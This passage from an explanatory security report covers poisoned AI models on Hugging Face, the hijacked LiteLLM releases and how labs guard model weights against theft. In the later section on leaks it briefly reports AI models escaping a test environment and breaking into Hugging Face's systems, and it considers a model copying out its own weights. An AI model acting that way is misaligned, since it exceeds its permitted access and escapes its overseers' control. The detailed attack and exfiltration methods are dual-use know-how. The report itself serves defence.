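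Even several scanners together can fail to flag a harmful file. In March 2026, a supposed Qwen2 model stayed on the hub for three days and was downloaded 108 times, although it was only a pickle file that opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that every scanner had either found no issue or not yet finished. A simple size check would have caught the file, because it was only 10.2 kilobytes, while a language model with a billion weights normally takes up at least hundreds of megabytes.

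### Publisher names that change hands

PoisonGPT relied on a misspelled name, but an attacker can sometimes get the real one. On Hugging Face, a model's address consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. If a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a different model at the old address, and any program that still uses that address will download it.

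*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes two ways an attacker can take over a publisher's old name on Hugging Face. If the publisher deleted its models, programs that use them stop working, and somebody will probably notice. But if the publisher first transferred the models to another account, perhaps after a merger, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model under it, the redirect stops and programs receive the attacker's version without interruption.

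The researchers tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models to their customers, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each they found models whose publishers no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of these publishers' names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, and deployed it through the service. Both times they gained access to the environment that ran the model. On Vertex AI the environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the system, and on Azure they got the permissions of the customer's endpoint, which an intruder could use as a starting point for further intrusion. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

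After a February 2025 report, Google began checking daily for models whose publishers had disappeared, and it blocks Vertex AI customers from deploying them. This does not protect programs that download models directly from the hub.

A publisher's name shows only who controls the account now. A developer gets much better evidence by requesting a fixed version. Hugging Face keeps its models in Git, a version control system that computes each version's identifier from its contents. If a new owner puts different files at the old address, the requested version isn't there and the download fails. The developer can also keep a private copy and check its hash before each use. Digital signatures on model files address the same weakness, because a new account holder wouldn't have the original publisher's key.

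Pinning a model to a specific version also protects against a publisher who turns malicious later. Someone who had pinned the first version of a Mir2k model would still have had the hidden program on their disk, but would not have received the template meant to start it. But security fixes don't arrive automatically either, so somebody has to review and approve each update.

Hashes can also help identify copies of a malicious file after an attack. On 29 November 2026, when Hugging Face had already disabled the five GGUF repositories, the website KIberblick looked up a model on Ollama, another service for sharing models. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that the model's hash exactly matched that of one of the malicious files and that the model had 173 downloads. A user who searched only for the disabled repository's name could have missed it.

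An intruder who broke into the hub itself could replace files under a genuine publisher's name, making names even less reliable. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models. Developers who had recorded hashes of the models they used before the break-in could check those models for tampering.

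### Which measures address which danger

| Measure | Altered weights | Code in the model file | Accompanying code and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Catch broad damage but rarely a single edit | No help | No help |
| Weight-only format | No help | Removes the route, barring flaws in the loader | No help |
| Scanner | No help | Catches many attacks, with false alarms | Catches some |
| Isolated machine without passwords or internet access | No help | Limits the damage | Limits the damage while the code stays there |
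| Reading scripts, settings and templates before use | No help | No help | Catches what a careful reader would notice |
| Fixed version | Blocks later changes | Blocks later changes | Blocks later changes if it covers every file |
| Hash from the original publisher | Detects any change since publication | Detects any change since publication | Detects any change if it covers every file |

The easiest good protection against harmful code is to choose a weight-only format and leave remote code switched off. A developer who needs a pickle file should scan it and open it on an isolated machine. Isolation helps less against a template like Mir2k's, because the user may copy the suggested command to another computer.

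Detecting altered weights depends almost entirely on having a hash from a publisher the developer trusts, and often there isn't one. Many GGUF files are conversions or modified versions that volunteers make from someone else's model, and converting a model changes its hash even if nobody has tampered with it. A developer can avoid the problem by downloading the original model and converting it themselves, which usually takes little compute compared with training.

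A hash check won't catch an edit made by the original publisher, because the hash will match. Huynh and Hardouin pointed out that publishing the training data and code wouldn't prove that the weights came from them, because small random differences in hardware and software make it practically impossible to train the same weights twice. Repeating the training would also cost too much for most customers. They proposed a cryptographic certificate, created during training, that ties a model's weights to the data and code behind it. Mithril had a commercial interest in the idea because it was developing a product to do this, but it is true that a hash recorded after training can't provide that link.

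## A hijacked software release: LiteLLM, 2026

A hash or signature doesn't help if an intruder controls the publisher's release process. This happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects other software to language models. Its release pipeline, the automated steps that build, sign and publish each version, produced a version that stole passwords and keys. After criminals published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, the company behind it had rebuilt the pipeline to prevent another attack.

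### Why attackers want a gateway

LiteLLM includes a library that lets a Python program call more than 100 language model services in the same format. It also includes a gateway, a server that an organisation runs between its staff and those services. The gateway connects to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon on their behalf, gives each team its own key, and records what each team spends.

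To do this, the gateway keeps the providers' keys together in a database. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for machine learning developers, points out that anyone who breaks into the server gets the keys to every account behind it. Keys can also leak by accident. On 18 March LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy users' keys in plain text into logs that administrators read.

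Criminals can immediately use stolen keys to run language models at the victim's expense, which security specialists call LLMjacking. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Wiz also found flaws that let an attacker run code on a gateway and steal its cloud credentials, which may give access to much more than language models.

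LiteLLM is also a good target because it is popular. In March, Trend Micro put its downloads at 3.4 million a day. Most of these probably come from automated systems that reinstall their software for every run, so a malicious version can spread widely before anyone has looked at it.

### March: a poisoned security scanner

Developers publish Python software on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public registry from which users install packages with a single command. Before a release, LiteLLM's pipeline ran a security scan with Trivy, an open-source tool that searches software for known flaws.

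A criminal group called TeamPCP had broken into Trivy and published a poisoned release on 19 March, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. In a written version of a town hall with users, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explained how the release reached their pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to use. All its steps shared one environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and to two registries of Docker images (packages that contain a program and everything it needs to run). The poisoned scanner could read these credentials, although scanning didn't require them.

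With the PyPI token, the attackers no longer needed LiteLLM's pipeline. They uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys from the user's machine and sent them to the attackers. Version 1.82.8 did this whenever Python started, even if the running program didn't use LiteLLM.

PyPI quarantined the two versions after about 40 minutes. Boost Security found that the attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public report of the attack, and made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

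According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version, or installed another package that depends on it, could have received a malicious release. Users of the official Docker image were not affected because LiteLLM builds it from a list that fixes the version of each package.

Estimates of the damage vary. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated pipelines. Some of the exposed credentials may not have been used, so the first figure is closer to an upper limit on the number of organisations that suffered further harm. Mercor, which supplies AI companies with training data written by experts, was the first named victim to confirm that the attack had affected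 it. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP.

### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM stopped releasing new versions for a week. It replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches (parallel copies of its code) that an attacker might have misused, and brought in the security firms Mandiant and Veria Labs. Version 1.83.0, released on 30 March, was the first from the new pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* release notes.

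Under the new design, unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing would each run in an isolated environment, and LiteLLM put validation and release in different repositories. If someone poisoned the scanner again, it would run in an environment without publishing credentials.

LiteLLM also stopped keeping a permanent password for PyPI and adopted Trusted Publishing. Under this system, a package's owner first tells PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish the package. At release time, GitHub gives the running workflow a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns an upload token that expires within minutes, so a stolen token soon becomes useless.

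LiteLLM began signing its Docker images with cosign. It also made version labels permanent on one of its two Docker registries, so that nobody could later replace a good image labeled 1.83.0 with a bad one. It planned to pin the tools in its own pipeline to specific versions, identified by hash, and to wait a while before adopting new ones.

One measure was still only a plan when LiteLLM announced the new pipeline. Build provenance is a signed record, made by the build service, of how a particular file came about. It gives the file's hash, the source code that went in and the process that ran. An industry framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades such records by how hard they are to forge:

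- At build level 1 a record exists, but someone who controls the build could invent its contents.
- At level 2 a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps.

Provenance would have worked well against the March attack if users had checked it. The attackers uploaded their files from outside the pipeline, so they couldn't have obtained genuine provenance records for them.

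### October: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers published the fullest account of the second attack, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), two days after the malicious release. The account corrects several statements the company made during the investigation. For example, the company first believed that the attacker had found a GitHub token in the logs of one of the company's own gateways.

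The attack began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM mistakenly added a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool in which AI agents wrote changes to code and submitted them to GitHub. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file, and listed the exposed keys to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

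Overwriting the file did little good. GitHub can keep an overwritten version available to anyone who knows its identifier, and Jensen and Wang link to this one. Even if GitHub had deleted it, anyone who had already copied the key could have kept using it. Revoking a key makes every copy useless, so it should come before any cleanup.

On 10 October, 136 days after the mistake, the attacker used the key to get into the agent platform. There they found the GitHub token that the agents used to submit their work. The agents needed only enough access to propose changes, but LiteLLM had given them an unrestricted token from the organisation owner's account, so the attacker now had the owner's access to every repository. GitHub also treats tokens of this type as having already passed two-factor authentication, so it didn't ask for a second proof of identity before sensitive changes.

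The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to copy out any secrets the automated systems could read. The workflows captured two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for several other internal systems. The attacker searched those systems mainly for keys to language model services.

With three people's tokens, the attacker could use one account to propose a change and another to approve it. The attacker tried to change the release repository so that the pipeline would take its code from one they controlled. This failed because the release repository had strict rules on who could approve changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off those rules and made the change.

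Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release, and a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. But LiteLLM had relaxed the approval step earlier that week because it was releasing software unusually often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used a different engineer's token for each step. Jensen and Wang say that the owner's token could have removed the requirement anyway, and that the attacker probably used the engineers' tokens to be less conspicuous in the logs.

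The pipeline then did its usual work on the attacker's code.

| Time on 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | Version 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images appear |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | The PyPI release is frozen |
| 14:20 | The last Docker images are gone |

LiteLLM needed almost an hour longer for the Docker images because it found out about the hijack before 6 a.m. in California and had to wake the people with access to that registry. It then removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was sure of, and started replacing all its credentials.

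LiteLLM established these times and the chain of events from its own logs, while the figures for the effect on users come from security companies. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports Wiz's estimate that people and automated systems downloaded the malicious package about 49,000 times. The number of victims is probably much lower, partly because security companies download new packages to examine them. Wiz also said that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models those logins could reach. This fits LLMjacking. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

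Anyone who installed 1.107.0 on a connected machine had to assume that the attacker had everything the machine could reach. Removing the package therefore wasn't enough, and LiteLLM told users to replace every password and key accessible from it. The company's own experience with the master key shows how easy it is to miss a credential in such a clean-up. A list with an owner and a deadline for each credential would help, but the only way to confirm that an old key no longer works is to try it.

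### How the March measures held up

LiteLLM had designed its new pipeline to prevent a repeat of the attack it had just suffered, in which a thief used a stolen password to publish from outside the pipeline. But in October the attacker was working inside the pipeline and had permission to change it.

| Measure | What happened in October | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated stages | The attacker controlled the release stage and had no need to reach it from another one | Bypassed |
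| Fewer secrets in automated systems | The attacker's workflows still found two engineers' tokens | Failed |
| A separate release repository | Its rules blocked the first attempt, and the owner's token then switched them off | Bypassed |
| Short-lived PyPI credentials | PyPI recognised the genuine pipeline and accepted the upload | Bypassed |
| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious images | Bypassed |
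| Permanent version labels | Version 1.107.0 was new, so the attacker overwrote nothing | Never applied |
| Fixed versions of pipeline tools | No poisoned tool was involved | Never applied |
| Build provenance | LiteLLM had announced it only as a plan | Not part of the March rebuild |

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM said that the attacker had needed to compromise "multiple independent security controls". The later account of the attack makes this hard to accept. The controls were separate, but the owner's token gave the attacker power over nearly all of them. It could override the repository's rules and the approval step, and it gave the attacker a way to get the other tokens.

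The most useful changes would therefore have been outside the pipeline. If LiteLLM had revoked the master key in May, or if the key had expired after 90 days, the login on 10 October would have failed. If the agents had used an account that could only propose changes to one repository, the attacker could have done nothing more with it. Both measures are inexpensive and well established, though the second takes some work because somebody has to find out which permissions each tool needs. Limiting the power of the owner's account is harder because somebody has to be able to change the rules. A company can reserve that account for rare occasions, never create long-lasting tokens for it, and alert several people whenever the account is used to change a release rule.

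The office device was a sound idea, though a busy team understandably found it inconvenient. On 6 October LiteLLM had begun publishing separate public and private releases while it fixed a serious flaw. Its release engineers spent most of the next three weeks on this and other backports (fixes to older versions). The company doesn't blame this work for the attack. The attacker could have removed the approval step, but the device would have forced them to do something more visible.

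### What a signature proves when the signer is compromised

Users normally infer from a valid signature that the publisher meant to release the file. In October, however, LiteLLM's official pipeline signed a malicious image with the official key, so users who ran LiteLLM's recommended check on it would have seen it pass.

The signature would have helped against someone who broke into a Docker registry and replaced an image, or who uploaded one with a stolen registry password. Signing is therefore still useful, but the October attack shows that it doesn't protect against tampering that happens before an image is signed.

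Build provenance goes back one step further, to the source code. It would have exposed version 1.107.0 only if the record was complete enough and the user's software compared it with the expected source. The build service would have written an accurate record, but the pipeline was running in LiteLLM's own release repository, so a record that named only that repository would have looked normal. If the record also named the repository from which the pipeline had fetched the package, a user who accepted only code from the official repository would have seen the difference, but a user who only checked that a record existed would not.

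Someone could also have compared the release with the public source code, as the security company SafeDep did on the day of the attack (Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*). The label for 1.107.0 in LiteLLM's repository pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0. The published source package matched a later state of the code, except for five edited files. The packages that users installed contained three files that were not in the public repository.

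This check is strong evidence because the attacker would have had to put the malicious code in public view to pass it, but it isn't easy to automate. Four of the five edited files contained a harmless change that also appeared in LiteLLM's legitimate releases, so a strict comparison would have flagged those releases too. Someone would have to keep an up-to-date list of normal differences. After the March attack, LiteLLM had made a similar comparison for releases 1.78.0 to 1.82.6. Repeating it for each new version, on a system that the GitHub owner's account couldn't alter, would probably have stopped 1.107.0 before users could install it.

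### Fixing versions and waiting a day

Users had a simpler defence, which was to pin a version so that the installer fetched that one instead of the newest. On 21 October the newest version was malicious for 104 minutes, and anyone who told PyPI's installer to fetch "litellm" during that time without specifying a version got it. Users who had pinned version 1.106.2 still got 1.106.2. Pinning had also protected users of the official Docker image in March.

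At the March rate of 3.4 million downloads a day, PyPI would have served about 245,000 copies of LiteLLM in 104 minutes. Wiz's estimate of 49,000 is a fifth of that. The other four-fifths were presumably older versions, which gives a rough idea of how many users pin, though the daily rate may well have changed by October.

In October the official Docker images were malicious too. Docker images carry labels called tags, and a publisher can move some of them from one image to another. During the attack the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). A cautious user might easily have chosen "main-stable" because of its name. The safe way to pin an image is by its digest, a hash of its contents.

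Pinning only postpones the decision about when to update. A user who moved a pin to 1.107.0 at noon on 21 October would still have installed the malware. Many organisations therefore install a new version only after it has been public for some time. A one-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes in March and less than three hours in October. Waiting works because other people examine new releases in the meantime. If everyone waited, security companies like SafeDep would still scan new packages, but nobody would notice the crashes and strange network traffic that sometimes reveal an attack.

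Waiting also delays security fixes, so a reasonable rule is to wait by default and install an urgent fix early only after someone has reviewed the changes. Small teams may not have anyone who can review them.

A developer can also avoid some packages. On 11 May the security company Aikido found that attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and of two on PyPI. One of the affected packages was the official one for calling Mistral's language models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral directly over the web instead of using that package. Writing one's own connection to a service takes extra work and can introduce bugs, so it makes most sense when the package it replaces does something simple.

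### Signing without a stored key

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October, when it was treating every credential as stolen. On 15 November it moved to "keyless" signing, which replaces the stored key with one that exists for only a few minutes. The pipeline creates a new key for each release and proves its identity to a certificate authority, much as it does to PyPI. The authority issues a short-lived certificate that links the key to that workflow. The pipeline then signs the image, a public log records the signature, and the pipeline discards the key.

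With keyless signing, an intruder can no longer steal a signing key one month and use it the next. Users also learn which workflow signed an image, in addition to who owned the key. But it wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the authority would have issued a certificate to the genuine workflow. Its main benefit in such a case would be the public log. LiteLLM could have a separate system monitor the log and raise an alarm if a signature appears when nobody has planned a release.

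### Fixing flaws in private first

LiteLLM's other big change is to what it tells the public about its flaws, and when. Open-source developers usually publish a security fix and a description of the flaw at about the same time. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated. This used to take skill and time. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that anyone can now ask an AI model to do it, so attacks begin when the fix comes out rather than when the description does.

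LiteLLM had tested a different approach that month. On 6 October it finished a fix for a critical flaw that affected only gateways with an enterprise licence. An attacker who could reach such a gateway over the network could become its administrator without logging in, and in some configurations could then run code on the machine. The company gave its enterprise customers access to the fixed versions through a private registry, then published them with a description of the flaw on 27 October.

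Jensen and colleagues call the pilot successful but are frank about its drawbacks. LiteLLM had to build, test and publish each release twice. Making sure that every customer knew about the fix and had installed it was harder, so the embargo lasted a week longer than planned. The registry also had the unintended benefit of protecting the enterprise customers who used it from the malicious 1.107.0, which the attacker had published only through the public channels.

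LiteLLM has since opened a permanent private registry for fixes to the most severe flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits has reviewed LiteLLM's code in a programme it runs with OpenAI, and LiteLLM expects to release a series of fixes over three to four weeks. Most will be public from the start, but those for the most severe flaws will go to the private registry first.

The obvious objection is that users of the free version wait longer for these fixes. They lost nothing in the pilot, because the flaw didn't affect them. A flaw in the shared code would be different. Suppose LiteLLM holds back a fix for 14 days, and on each day there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. The chance that this happens during the embargo is

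1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

and free users would have no fix to install if it did. At 5% a day, the chance is about 51%. AI models make this more likely too, since an attacker can use one to search for flaws in the public code without waiting for a fix. The fix may also leak. Every customer with access to the private registry can compare the two versions, and so can an intruder who has broken into just one of those customers.

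Free users gain nothing from the delay. When the fix becomes public, they have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw, just as they would have two weeks earlier. Publishing at once would put paying customers in the same position. An embargo can therefore reduce the total harm while increasing the risk to people who don't pay, and it is easier to defend if it is short and ends early at any sign of an attack. LiteLLM says it will still publish every fix and is looking at ways to include users of the open-source version. Including them would be fairer, but attackers can be open-source users too, so LiteLLM would have to decide whom to trust with the fixes.

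## Protecting model weights on training and serving machines

A developer can't replace stolen weights the way LiteLLM could replace every password and key that the attacker might have copied in the October hijacking. Training a new model would take a long time and a lot of money, and the thief would still have the old one.

Someone who steals the weights also escapes every restriction on the model, because hidden scores, query limits, account checks and monitoring all depend on people reaching the model through the provider's servers. Running a stolen copy gives the thief open-box access, and they can fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. They can also use the copy, instead of a surrogate, to prepare attacks on the developer's live service.

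*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is a common reference on preventing the theft of model weights. It cites an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million to train. Running a model of this kind costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. To use stolen weights, a thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

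### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways attackers could get a model's weights, sorted into nine groups.

| Kind of attack | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about |
| Using existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
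| Undermining the access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor in an encryption product |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Extracting part of the model through its API |
| Reaching isolated data or networks | 3 | Picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a device in an office |
| Supply chain | 3 | Breaking into a supplier that has access |
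| Using people | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes against real organisations. The experts rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, and judged eight realistic only for the two strongest classes. They mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their views on physical attacks, attacks through suppliers and spying varied widely, probably because less of the evidence is public.

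Strong protection against one group of attacks does little against another. For example, good software security won't stop a foreign government's spy from posing as a campaigner for openness and getting a file from an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

### Five levels of security

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should be able to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the lower levels.

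| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access controls, standard cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside testing |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that make copying hard, approval by two people |
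| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers |

The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, differ mainly in how much effort a state puts into the attacks they should stop. Leading states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that require SL5.

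SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight. Each layer should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight about one in 15,000. This calculation doesn't hold if one account can switch off several layers, as the owner's token could at LiteLLM.

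### Fewer copies, fewer people

Every copy of the weights gives attackers another chance to steal them. At SL3, a developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed locations, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any additional full copy.

The next step is to let people use the weights without being able to read them. A researcher who is fine-tuning a model can send in examples and get back the results of calculations, but can't open the weight file. Someone has to check such an interface carefully, because if it includes a function that returns a single weight, an engineer could copy the whole model by calling that function once for every weight.

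Some work needs broader access. As a benchmark for SL3, RAND suggests that no more than 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights with limited output, no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network, and no more than 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts thought that weights couldn't be secure unless access was cut to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

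If two people must approve access to the weights, one dishonest employee or one stolen account isn't enough to get them. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval, which expires automatically. An attacker who controls two accounts can still approve their own request, as happened at LiteLLM. SL4 therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours before any change to the code that controls access, so that other people have time to notice it.

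### Encryption and isolation

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, provided the key isn't on the same disk. Developers can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs encryption without revealing the key.

A model can't normally run while its weights are encrypted, so the server has to decrypt them, and an intruder on that server may be able to read them from memory. To prevent this, confidential computing keeps the decryption key inside a protected area of the processor, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step. In mid-2024, however, the technology wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone who could tamper with the chip.

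Disconnecting the machines from outside networks blocks most remote attacks. A developer can do this for stored copies of the weights and for some research, but not for copies that serve customers. At SL5, all copies are completely isolated except those in production use. RAND said that protecting production copies to SL5 would need further research, and it proposed a device like a hardware security module, built to run models.

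### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Weights are much larger than most secrets. An employee can memorise a password or photograph a design, but a leading model's weights can take up a terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) or more. A developer can use this by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. If S is the size of the file and r the permitted rate, the time needed to take it is

t = S / r

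The table applies this to a one-terabyte file, using example limits from RAND. The first row shows an ordinary fast connection with no limit.

| Permitted rate | Whole file (1,000 GB) | Compressed to a quarter (250 GB) | A tenth of the file (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 5% of the file a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
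| 1% of the file a year (SL3) | 100 years | 25 years | 10 years |
| 400 KB an hour (SL3) | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |

The middle column matters because a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Cutting a model's weights from 16 bits each to 4 shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, and the model still works fairly well. A thief might also get something dangerous from only part of a model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size.

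At SL5, several people must review and approve each transfer out of the isolated network, though the limit looks looser than the one for SL4, which applies to an automatic connection.

A limit on how much data each person can take out is much weaker than a limit on the total. In one of RAND's examples, at most 50 approved researcher accounts can each take out 1 GB a month. One researcher would need 83 years to remove the whole weights file, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for a tenth of it. RAND also suggests limiting the total to less than 1% of the file a year, which would leave the 50 researchers less than 10 GB a year between them. A developer would have to choose between that total and the monthly allowance of 1 GB each.

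Alarms have a similar weakness. If an alarm goes off when more than 10 GB leaves in a day, a thief who takes 5 GB a day never triggers it and has the compressed model after 50 days. An alarm for sudden bursts therefore needs a second limit on the total data that leaves over months.

Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to the machines that serve customers. If a million people each receive 20 kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out 7,300 GB a year, while the SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model is 50 GB. The developer could divide the work among about 150 separately protected copies, but an intruder who controlled many of them could take a different piece of the model from each. The experts had a "heated debate" about these limits, which some called very useful and cheap and others thought ineffective and harmful to ordinary work.

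### What Anthropic has promised

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it hadn't determined that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The announcement doesn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude, though publishing the rate would also help a thief plan.

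According to Anthropic's accompanying report, the standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request that access.

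The last exclusion is significant because those people are among the best placed to steal a model. Anthropic had widened it that same month. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Requiring approval by two people still makes theft harder for this group, but the standard doesn't cover them. SL3 does cover insiders, so the two standards aren't equivalent despite their similar names.

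Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it had committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now argues that some commitments make sense only if other developers match them. In its July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a recommendation to the whole industry that models able to replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research would probably need security close to SL4. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious security research. It had started two such projects by April, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026).

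Competition is a stronger argument against pausing AI development than against securing model weights. If one developer pauses, its rivals can overtake it, and the world may be no safer. Protecting weights well keeps a developer's own model from being stolen, whatever its rivals do. But it also slows the developer down, so competitive pressure is still a real concern.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published on Substack, puts leading AI companies at about SL3. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, thought that most were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. The speaker noted that companies don't state their level publicly, so both of these outside estimates are partly guesswork.

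Existing independent checks reveal little about how well model weights are protected. Anthropic has hired outside auditors and penetration testers, and holds several standard security certifications. It says that audits of its first ASL-3 design produced "important suggestions", but doesn't list them. Certifications show that a company has sensible procedures and follows them, but not whether a skilled criminal group could steal the weights. A more useful test would be for an outside team to try to steal them, and for the company to publish how far the team got once the problems were fixed.

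### Known leaks and intrusions

RAND counted one clear case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, and the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that one of its models had leaked.

Two intrusions reported later reached something other than weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day the company began a limited release. The group could use the model, which is serious, but Anthropic could cut off that access, which it couldn't do if the group had stolen the weights.

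The public record probably leaves out the most skilled attacks, because skilled intruders often stay hidden for years. Requiring thefts to be reported would help a little. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that US rules on advanced AI should classify the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident".

The intruder could also be an AI model. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that OpenAI said its own systems were responsible for the July break-in at Hugging Face, after escaping from a test environment. A model with these skills might try to copy its own weights to an outside machine. Limits on outgoing data would slow it down as they would a human thief, but the developer has to make sure the model can't change those limits.

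### Running somebody else's model

NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries, is for organisations that run another company's models on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends many of the same measures: two-person control over access to the weights, encryption with the key in a hardware security module, and storage in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network. It also advises operators to turn off communication hardware they don't need and to limit what their APIs return to the data a task requires.

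The agencies also address problems that RAND does not cover. They advise operators to ask the developer for a threat model, which describes the attacks the developer expects. Operators should also be able to cut all incoming connections in an emergency, and should permanently delete temporary models and keys when a job is finished.

Which protections are worthwhile depends on the model. A hospital running an unmodified open model gains nothing by hiding the weights, because anyone can download them, but it still needs to stop intruders from altering them. If it has fine-tuned the model on patients' records, it also needs to keep the weights secret, because an attacker might be able to recover some of the records from them.

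### Costs and doubts

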